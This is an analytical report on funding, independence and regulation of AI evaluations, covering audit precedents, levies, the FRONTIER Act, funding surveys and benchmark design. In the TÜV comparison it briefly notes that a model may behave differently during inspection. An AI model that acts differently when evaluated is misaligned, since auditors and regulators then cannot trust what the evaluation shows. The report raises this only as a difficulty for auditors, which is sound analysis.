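The United States introduced that kind of inspection for accountants after Enron collapsed. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned millions in consulting fees from the company and, according to Koivula and Tlaie, ignored signs of fraud. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to their clients. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that reviews auditors' work. Public companies and securities dealers must pay a fee to support the board, and a government regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it.

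*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, with the power to revoke accreditation. Kalkar and colleagues go further and use the PCAOB as one model for a fund that would pay for evaluations. The PCAOB is a better precedent for the first idea than the second, because its fee pays for oversight, while public companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

Drug regulation is a closer precedent for paying through a central body. Since 1992, American drug makers have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their trials. A company that dislikes the reviewer can't hire another one. But the agency can refuse approval, and it reviews clinical trials, which are an established way of finding out whether a drug works.

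### Pooled funds and other sources of money

Koivula and Tlaie propose a common fund that would choose and pay the assessors and move them to a different lab after a set period. Each leading lab would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Koivula and Tlaie estimate this contribution at roughly $10–50 million per company. Even $50 million is no more than a quarter of what Anthropic expects to invest each year in its partnership with Accenture. Labs could therefore easily afford the levy, but a fund of that size might struggle to compete for staff with evaluators that labs pay directly.

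Their fund would start as a voluntary scheme, so a lab that disliked the results could leave. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory version. Evaluators would bid for each job, and an allocation committee would compare prices only among bids that were technically good enough. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict or lack of qualifications, but couldn't pick its own. Part of the money would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Evaluators would get no bonus for a good result or for finding more faults.

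A trust is another way to put money out of a lab's reach. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about users' posts, through an irrevocable trust, so it can't take the money back. The trust initially received $130 million to cover six years, and its trustees must agree before anyone can end a board member's contract. But Meta decides whether to add more money, so the board becomes dependent on the company again as the trust runs down.

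Public funding means evaluators don't need money from the labs, but it exposes them to elections, spending cuts and government pay limits. Public budgets can also be small, as the maintainers of Inspect Evals found. Another option is to combine public and industry money. The US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution and uses separate committees to oversee and review its research.

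Philanthropy pays for METR and most of Epoch AI's work, and it suits research that no lab or government has asked for. It is a poor way to fund evaluations that the law requires every year, because a foundation can change its priorities while the law stays in force. A levy is probably the best way to fund compulsory evaluations, with donations left to pay for new methods and for tests that the law doesn't require.

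### How far accounting is a guide

Illinois requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards". Such standards cover how auditors collect evidence, document it and stay independent. They work well for checking whether a lab ran the tests it promised, since there should be records, but they don't provide a way to judge whether those tests were good enough.

Accountants also have agreed rules for what counts as revenue or debt, but no equivalent rules exist for how much risk a safeguard removes. Auditors can therefore answer the question Illinois chose today, but they can't yet reliably answer the more important one that the FRONTIER Act adds.

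Koivula and Tlaie argue that AI should have institutions like Germany's TÜV inspection system before its first disaster. TÜV grew out of an association that more than 20 entrepreneurs founded to inspect and insure steam boilers after one exploded at a German brewery in 1865. The comparison supports their point about timing, but AI models are harder to inspect than boilers. A qualified technician could have spotted the fault in the brewery's boiler, while an AI evaluator often doesn't know what a fault would look like, and the model may behave differently during the inspection.

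### The case against mandates

Cost is the easiest objection to answer for the largest labs. Koivula and Tlaie's lower figure of $10 million would be a noticeable 2% of revenue for a lab just above the Illinois threshold, but a tiny fraction for one that spends tens of billions. Repeating similar audits for several states would be more wasteful. The FRONTIER Act would prevent this by overriding state rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the Illinois law among the laws the bill would override. If Congress passed the bill and then funded it badly, Illinois couldn't make up for that with its own audit rules.

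A more serious worry is that compulsory audits could create false confidence. If no one can measure a risk well, an official report may reassure the public without making anyone safer, and evaluators under time pressure may just work through a checklist. This is a good argument against treating a clean report as permission to release a model, but a weaker one against checking whether labs keep their promises, since that requires no new science.

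Legislators can also delay requirements until evaluators are ready. The Illinois audits begin in 2028, and MultiState estimates that this leaves about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. Under the FRONTIER Act, labs wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the government licensed the first one able to take on a client.

Licensing could shut out small evaluators. A researcher like Håvard Tveit Ihle can build a useful benchmark, but can't inspect a whole company or pay for a secure office. The FRONTIER Act would let an IVO subcontract part of its work to specialists, and would have Congress's audit office report every year on barriers to entry. Kalkar and colleagues suggest designating small evaluators for particular kinds of test and requiring less paperwork from them. The Act would also protect licensed IVOs from most lawsuits over catastrophes, a risk that only very large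 firms could otherwise take. Victims could sue only over deaths or serious injuries that an IVO caused through wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the usual penalties for careless work.

Labs also risk having too much influence over the rules, because they have most of the relevant expertise and California will need their engineers in its working groups. Kalkar and colleagues point out that the small pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with the labs' staff, so disclosure and waiting periods are more practical than excluding everyone with past ties to a lab.

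Evaluators who are independent of the labs can still share one view of which harms matter. Illinois and the FRONTIER Act define catastrophic risk in almost the same words, and a draft bill Anthropic offered to Congress uses similar thresholds. None of the three would cover an AI system that wrongly rejected thousands of job applicants. Kalkar and colleagues want IVOs to cover such everyday harms too, and warn that people with similar training and social circles may overlook the same problems.

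Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI in everyday use, so they have an interest in this argument. Their point still deserves an answer, because a state that licenses evaluators will partly decide which harms get studied. Connecticut's pilot covers AI systems and lets the state choose the risks, so it leaves more room to study everyday harms than the Illinois law does.

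## What the cases share, and which benchmarks are adopted

The seven cases divide the five roles very differently. In this table, WeirdML represents the one-person benchmarks, and EleutherAI's harness represents the volunteer projects.

| Case | Writes the test | Runs it | Pays | Holds the answers | Decides what to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeirdML | Håvard Tveit Ihle | Ihle | Ihle at first, now METR | Ihle, except for six public tasks | Ihle |
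| SWE-bench Verified | Princeton group, edited by OpenAI | Mostly labs | Princeton group, OpenAI for the editing, labs for their own runs | Anyone | Whoever runs it |
| EleutherAI's harness | Each benchmark's authors, with volunteers adapting the code | Anyone | Whoever runs it | Mostly anyone | Whoever runs it |
| First Proof | Mathematicians | First Proof | Labs, foundations and DARPA | The problems' authors and First Proof | First Proof |
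| FrontierMath | Mathematicians working for Epoch AI | Epoch AI and OpenAI | Mostly OpenAI | Epoch AI, and OpenAI for most problems | Each for its own runs |
| Arena | Visitors | Arena | Investors and labs | Nobody, since visitors vote | Arena, but private scores go only to the lab |
| METR | METR | METR | Donors, with free tokens from labs | METR | METR, after labs remove confidential material |

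Outsiders wrote all of these tests, although OpenAI chose which SWE-bench tasks to keep. All the evaluators depend on labs for models, whether they buy access like any customer or negotiate for unreleased versions.

An evaluation's funding is a poor guide to who controls its scores. First Proof accepts donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, yet neither can see the problems early or hold back a bad result. Labs paid nothing for the original SWE-bench, but they choose the settings for their own runs and decide whether to report the results. Funding has more influence over which tests exist and who maintains them. The maintainers of Inspect Evals, for example, couldn't pay for repairs.

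These are some of the best-known outside evaluations, so they can't show how common each arrangement is. Two surveys give a wider view.

### Two surveys of the field

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation behind it and that organisation's funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. About 166 were external, or roughly two per card, and the same few outside evaluators appear in several labs' cards. Some of these evaluators received money from labs they help to evaluate. The rest of the funding came largely from a small group of foundations, companies and governments, and was more concentrated than chance would explain.

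The study could count only what evaluators and funders disclose, which is often very little. Counting also gives a quick check the same weight as a month-long investigation. And WeirdML, Arena and First Proof mostly publish outside system cards, so the 68% covers the evidence labs present about their own models, not all outside tests.

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied harms that most capability tests ignore. They compared 186 reports that model makers published at release with 248 later sources, 211 of which came entirely from outsiders. The makers included universities and nonprofits as well as labs. The study covered seven topics:

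- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
- unequal performance for different groups of people
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A source scored 0 on a topic if it reported nothing, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for concrete results with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result. Model makers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64.

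These averages exaggerate the difference. Reuel and colleagues found the outside papers by searching for each topic, and a paper that turns up in a search for bias tests has nearly always tested for bias. A model maker's report, by contrast, gets a zero for every topic it leaves out. If outside papers were scored the same way, one that covered bias perfectly and nothing else would average only 3 ÷ 7, or about 0.4, so the outside papers' average of 2.64 must exclude topics that a paper didn't cover. The search also kept only peer-reviewed papers, which tend to describe their methods. A fairer comparison would use only the topics that each report mentions.

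The study measured how fully people reported their tests, not whether the tests were sound. Some of its authors disclosed that they had worked on models or evaluations in the sample.

The findings about what nobody reports are more reliable. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8%) mentioned the working conditions of labellers and moderators. Outsiders reported almost nothing on the subject either, because only the company knows whom it hired and what it paid them. They have the same difficulty with energy use and training costs. Outsiders can evaluate a model's behaviour when the lab doesn't report on it, but they need the lab to disclose how it built the model.

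Reporting on environmental costs also fell after the third quarter of 2023, and its average score two years later was only 0.18. The evidence of a decline in reporting on bias is weaker. Meta described its bias tests well for its early Llama models and only vaguely for the latest one in the study. But the average score for bias reporting across all makers rose from 0.32 to 1.09 in the final quarter, which covered just 11 models.

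Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people who worked for model makers to find out why. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said that they play down bias in the current political climate. Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they don't want to look bad. Others blamed a lack of staff and good methods. Several interviewees said that sensitive content gets more attention, partly because offensive output embarrasses corporate customers.

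Ten anonymous interviews can't show how common these motives are, but the motives are consistent with the fall in environmental reporting. Companies that once published environmental figures evidently knew how to produce them.

### A few funders behind many evaluators

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies almost all of Epoch AI's listed donations. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* calls it the biggest player among the organisations that could receive Anthropic employees' money. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The couple's foundation, Good Ventures, also funds research on evaluation, and Dave and colleagues list it among the funders of their simulation. Evaluators also pay one another. METR covers WeirdML's API costs, and Epoch AI lists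 METR as a 2025 client for a software engineering benchmark.

When a few donors fund a field, one donor's change of plans can hurt many evaluators at once. itbb's *Who Funds the Watchdogs* points to Redwood Research, whose annual revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. The fall may look worse than it was, because nonprofits often record a multi-year grant in full in its first year, and Redwood kept working by spending its savings. But an evaluator that can't predict its income will struggle to offer staff long contracts or promise to maintain a benchmark.

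Shared donors also create a political problem. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, notes that many evaluators get money from the same sources as groups that campaign for laws requiring evaluations. Opponents can say that the campaigners are finding work for their sister organisations. Leicht would make evaluators ordinary businesses with no role in the campaign, hired by government institutes and civil society groups. Without buyers other than the labs, though, evaluators would depend on income from the companies they assess, as credit rating agencies do.

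Some of the donors also have personal ties to the people they fund or to labs. In its 2023 call for benchmarks, Open Philanthropy named METR's tasks as an example of eligible work. It disclosed in a footnote that Ajeya Cotra, who led the call, was married to Paul Christiano, the founder of the organisation that METR grew out of. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, has publicly disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president.

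The financial ties may soon matter more. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* describes Coefficient Giving as "a favorite of Anthropic executives" and expects it to be one of two main channels for new AI wealth, along with the OpenAI Foundation. The Next Web cites an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees hold about $370 billion in philanthropic assets, and argues that independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI is "becoming a derivative" of the companies' valuations.

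If that happens, a fall in Anthropic's value could shrink the budgets of the people who check its models. An evaluator might also hesitate to publish a finding that would make its funder poorer. METR refuses gifts that lab employees make or direct, but such a rule is hard to apply once a large foundation has mixed the money with other donations.

The funders have several answers. They disclose personal ties, as Open Philanthropy did in its call, so readers can allow for them. According to itbb, Coefficient Giving has asked for more funders. Transformer also reports that nobody could claw back the employees' past gifts if the AI industry collapsed, whereas grants from the FTX Future Fund were clawed back after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX failed in 2022. Evaluators would therefore keep the money they had already received, but they would still lose the next grant.

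None of this is evidence that a donor has changed a result. Donors more clearly influence which questions evaluators study, and their published calls for proposals show how.

### What funders ask for

In November 2023, Open Philanthropy offered grants of $0.3–3 million for tests of AI agents. Its three main criteria were that a test should measure what it claims to measure, its hardest tasks should matter in the real world, and scores should rise gradually as models improve. To meet these criteria, applicants could give up low running costs, objective scoring, exact repeatability and a large number of tasks. A suitable task might take a professional several hours. Ten or twenty tasks could be enough, even if each cost thousands of dollars to run.

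The call led to $25 million in grants. Stanford received $2.9 million for a test of hacking ability (Open Philanthropy, *Stanford University LLM Cyberoffense Benchmark*), and New York University received $2.1 million for a similar project (Open Philanthropy, *New York University LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark*). Princeton received $1 million for a software engineering benchmark led by Karthik Narasimhan, who co-authored SWE-bench.

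*Thoughts on these $1M and $500k AI safety grants* objects that at least two of the grants helped to advance AI agents, because they went to professors who were developing them. Open Philanthropy had considered a similar argument, that benchmarks might speed up dangerous AI, and decided that the benefits outweighed the risk. SWE-bench supports the objection to some extent, since companies raced to beat it. But they had strong commercial reasons to build coding agents anyway, and without a public test outsiders would have known less about their progress.

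The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) offered much smaller sums in its 2024 bounty for tests of risky things that an agent might do alone, such as copying itself across the internet. Applicants whose designs it accepted received £2,000 for computing. UK AISI paid the rest, usually £3,000–£15,000 per task at £100–200 per hour of development, only after they delivered a test that met its criteria. Applicants had to follow its written standard and use its template so that the results would fit its existing collection. This is a cheap way to buy individual tasks, but the author bears the risk that UK AISI will reject the finished work. A grant better suits a small group that has to hire people before it has anything to show.

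In 2025, Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* set stricter criteria, requiring new benchmarks to concern abilities that could lead to a global catastrophe and to include tasks hard enough to stay useful as models improved. Open Philanthropy also asked authors to keep a representative set of questions private and measure how much models' scores on it differed from their scores on the public questions. It reported that British and American government institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release using two benchmarks from the first call, LAB-Bench for biology and Cybench for hacking.

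These calls filled real gaps but left others open. The 2023 call excluded tests of fairness, ethics and values, and the 2025 call sought benchmarks for catastrophic risks. A proposal to test whether an agent treats job applicants fairly couldn't have won a benchmark grant under the first call and would have struggled under the second. Independence from labs doesn't help researchers study a harm if their field's main donors have other priorities.

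### What makes a lab report a benchmark

Jason Wei, then at OpenAI, wrote in *Successful language model evals* that a benchmark needs a single overall score and must be easy to run if researchers are to adopt it. Wei liked BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, but thinks it failed to catch on because it had too many parts and needed two kinds of set-up. Wei also says the task has to matter. A test of whether a model closes brackets correctly, for example, can track progress well but reveal little about intelligence.

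Wei also recommends that benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions and very few errors, and stopped using Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, when GPT-4 became so good that its apparent mistakes were more likely to be errors in the answer key.

Labs have often ignored the last two conditions. GPQA-Diamond, Aider polyglot and SWE-bench Verified each have 500 questions or fewer. Labs kept reporting SWE-bench Verified scores for well over a year although at least 82 of its tasks had serious faults. A precise and correct score helps a researcher choose between two versions of a model, but a marketing department can use a less precise or less correct score if customers understand the task and the new model sets a record.

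A benchmark can only produce new records if scores have room to rise. In 2021, Bowman and Dahl complained in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* that models already scored so highly on standard tests that developers of better models could hardly show any improvement. Benchmark authors have learnt from this. *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, by shash42, quotes SWE-bench co-author Ofir Press advising people to launch benchmarks with the lowest scores possible. Scores on SWE-bench and FrontierMath both started at about 2%, and scores on ProgramBench started at zero.

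Low scores are a risky goal, though. The easiest way to get them is to keep only the questions that current models fail, and Bowman and Dahl warned that this hides the abilities the test is supposed to measure. It also concentrates errors. Suppose an author has 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong answer in the key, and a model solves 80% of the sound ones. The model fails 190 sound questions and, because it doesn't make the author's mistakes, all 50 faulty ones. If the author keeps only those 240, the share with wrong answers rises from 5% to 21%. This may be why OpenAI found so many faults among the SWE-bench Verified tasks that o3 couldn't solve reliably.

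shash42 suggests that authors should instead think of every way a model could get a high score, because labs will eventually find the easiest. An author who did this for SWE-bench might have noticed the fixes in the projects' stored history before the models did.

Once a few labs report a benchmark, the others have a reason to report it too, as they did with SWE-bench. This helps explain why a lab might keep reporting a test after its faults are well known. It also makes it hard for a new benchmark to replace an old one, even a worse one, because there are no other scores to compare the first one with.

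Labs sometimes use outside benchmarks in their safety decisions too. Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the tests that Anthropic used to judge whether a model could automate AI research. They included hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a data-cleaning task from METR, two sets of internal tasks, and a survey of staff. Tests used for this purpose must be difficult enough to show when a model becomes dangerous, but they don't need to impress customers.

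This account of adoption rests mostly on practitioners' advice and on benchmarks that succeeded. Many little-known benchmarks probably also have a single score, easy automatic marking and a meaningful task. A study that followed every benchmark published in one year, including the failures, would show how much these features matter compared with luck, a famous author or an early user like Cognition.

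### What a regulator needs

A regulator has less use for records. It needs a result that will mean the same thing next year and that a company can't easily dispute. Documentation makes a result harder to dispute. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), recommends that evaluators explain why they built a test, which risk or opportunity it concerns, and the setting in which its results apply. A regulator can then see whether, for example, a test of written advice supports a rule about agents that act on their own.

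The result also has to be relevant to a decision. Leicht argues that labs usually release a model whatever outside evaluators find, and that each alarming result without consequences makes the next one easier to ignore. If the model then does no obvious harm, critics can say the evaluators were wrong. Leicht suggests that evaluations should lead to a clear recommendation, ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and should say whether a finding concerns the current model or future ones.

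Few existing tests can support a recommendation against releasing a model. A low score can suggest that the model lacks a dangerous ability, but a high score often shows only that it has some of the skills involved. Open Philanthropy gives the example of Cybench, which measures skills that a serious attacker needs but doesn't directly test whether a model can discover valuable unknown software flaws. In its 2025 call, Open Philanthropy wanted tests where a high score would be compelling evidence that a model could cause serious harm.

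These needs conflict with what labs and funders want:

| | Lab promoting a model | Funder studying risk | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | Low scores now, quick gains later | Hard enough to last | Close to the level that triggers action |
| Scoring | Cheap and automatic | Human graders acceptable | Repeatable and open to challenge |
| Number of tasks | Enough to separate close rivals | Ten or twenty may be enough | Enough to defend a decision |
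| Changes over time | A new test when scores stop rising | Harder tests as models improve | The same test for several years |

A benchmark of 15 realistic tasks, each a day's work and marked by hand by experts, could have met Open Philanthropy's 2023 criteria. A lab would have little use for it in an announcement, because each task counts for almost 7 percentage points and most models of similar ability would tie. A regulator could use it to spot a large jump in ability, but a company whose model crossed a legal limit by one task would probably contest the marking.

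A lab may want to abandon a benchmark just when it has become familiar enough for a regulator to use in a rule. Saturation is a less serious problem for the regulator than errors or contamination. A benchmark on which every leading model scores 99% can't rank those models, but it can still show that a new model has passed a limit of 60%.

One way around the conflict is to use two tests for the same ability. Labs could run a cheap automatic test on every model, and outsiders could run the expensive one only on models that score above a set level. The cheap test would have to err on the side of false alarms, since nobody would further test a dangerous model that scored below that level.

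### Secret questions

Dave and colleagues used their simulated market to explore how keeping questions secret might affect how useful scores are. Each simulated lab has a level of ability in six areas: reasoning, coding, knowledge, safety, communication and acting as an agent. A benchmark's score is a weighted average of the six, and a customer's satisfaction is another, weighted by the customer's needs. The gap they studied is the benchmark's score minus the satisfaction of the customers whose needs are closest to its weights.

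In the main comparison, a private benchmark is hidden and also weights the six abilities somewhat differently from the public one. Suppose the public version of a medical test is 65% knowledge and 35% reasoning, and a model's levels are 40 for knowledge and 60 for reasoning. It scores 47. If the private version is 45% knowledge and 55% reasoning, the same model scores 51. User satisfaction doesn't change, so if it is 45, the gap between score and satisfaction grows from 2 points to 6.

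Dave and colleagues changed all 13 benchmarks from public to private in ten runs in which a Claude model made the decisions for the labs, the regulator and the funders. The gap narrowed on ten benchmarks and widened on clinical reasoning, legal reasoning and instruction following. It widened on those three in every run. In 50 runs with fixed rules instead of a language model, the gap narrowed on nine benchmarks and widened on four.

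They then tried private benchmarks with the same weights as the public ones. The consistent pattern disappeared, and each benchmark's gap widened in 40–70% of runs, about as often as expected by chance. The different weights, not secrecy, had therefore caused the pattern.

This result is partly arithmetic and partly a discovery about markets. In the runs with fixed rules, at least 93% of the change came from applying new weights to the same abilities, and very little came from labs changing what they worked on. But the weights alone don't predict the result. When Dave and colleagues applied them to the labs' starting abilities, the predicted change was in the wrong direction for three benchmarks. The labs first had to spend time improving the skills that the whole set of benchmarks rewarded, such as reasoning, before they could get undeserved credit from a private medical test.

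The results also depend on the researchers' choices. When they added a test of professional knowledge to the initial set of benchmarks, clinical and legal reasoning no longer widened in the runs with fixed rules. When they measured satisfaction only among customers who cared a lot about safety, four of the 13 benchmarks changed sides. The simulation also uses a single number to represent memorised answers, training for a test's format and deliberately harder questions, so it can't show how well secrecy prevents any one of them.

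A simulation like this can show that an effect is possible and what it depends on, but nobody has measured whether real private benchmarks shift credit this way. An evaluator with both public and private questions could test this by checking which set better predicts the models that experienced users prefer. Until then, evaluators can reduce the risk by choosing private questions at random from the same pool as the public ones, or by publishing how the two sets differ in subject and difficulty.

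### Public money

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, make an economic case for public funding. They treat a benchmark score as an imperfect signal of a model's quality:

score = quality + bias + (noise ÷ validity)

Bias is anything that predictably pushes scores away from the truth, such as contamination. Validity depends on how well the questions separate the leading models. If validity halves, the noise doubles. A question is most useful when it is about as hard as the best models can handle, and it becomes useless once they all solve it. As models improve, the useful questions get harder, fewer people can write them, and each replacement costs more than the last.

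The creator of a benchmark pays these costs but gets only part of the benefit, because customers, governments and rival labs can all use the scores. Suppose spending $x million on a benchmark is worth $4√x million to society. The net benefit to society is greatest at $4 million. A creator who keeps half the benefit does best to spend only $1 million, because each dollar after that earns the creator less than a dollar.

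Esposito and Zhang therefore recommend steady public or semi-public investment, with independent governance. They would keep the questions in current use secret but publish the procedures for writing, checking and retiring them. Publishing the procedures makes a benchmark easier to trust without exposing its questions, which would make it less useful over time. FrontierMath could have explained how reviewers checked its answers without revealing any of them.

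The model explains why private creators would spend too little, but the size of the shortfall depends on the share of the benefit they keep, which nobody has measured. The evidence that expert work is scarce comes from micro1, a platform for such experts, which would gain from more spending on their work.

The assumption that costs must keep rising is also questionable. SWE-bench and ProgramBench took hard tasks from existing software, and FrontierMath Erdős uses unsolved math problems. Experts still need to check the tasks in tests like these, but they don't always need to invent them. The assumption is more convincing for subjects such as medicine and law, where a computer usually can't confirm that an answer is right.

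Governments may not supply enough money either. Inspect Evals got much less from UK AISI than it asked for, and UK AISI's bounty payments would cover only a small part of a project like FrontierMath. Esposito and Zhang see a danger in private organisations deciding which abilities count as progress, and a public funder would gain the same power. Having several public funders with different priorities would spread that power and make a single budget cut less likely to end a benchmark.

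Public funding also doesn't guarantee that anyone will use a benchmark. A government institute can include one in its own tests if labs let it examine their models, as happened with Cybench and LAB-Bench. Without that access, labs would still have to agree to run the benchmark themselves, and it would be hard to persuade them to run a careful test that is slow, costly and unlikely to produce a record score.
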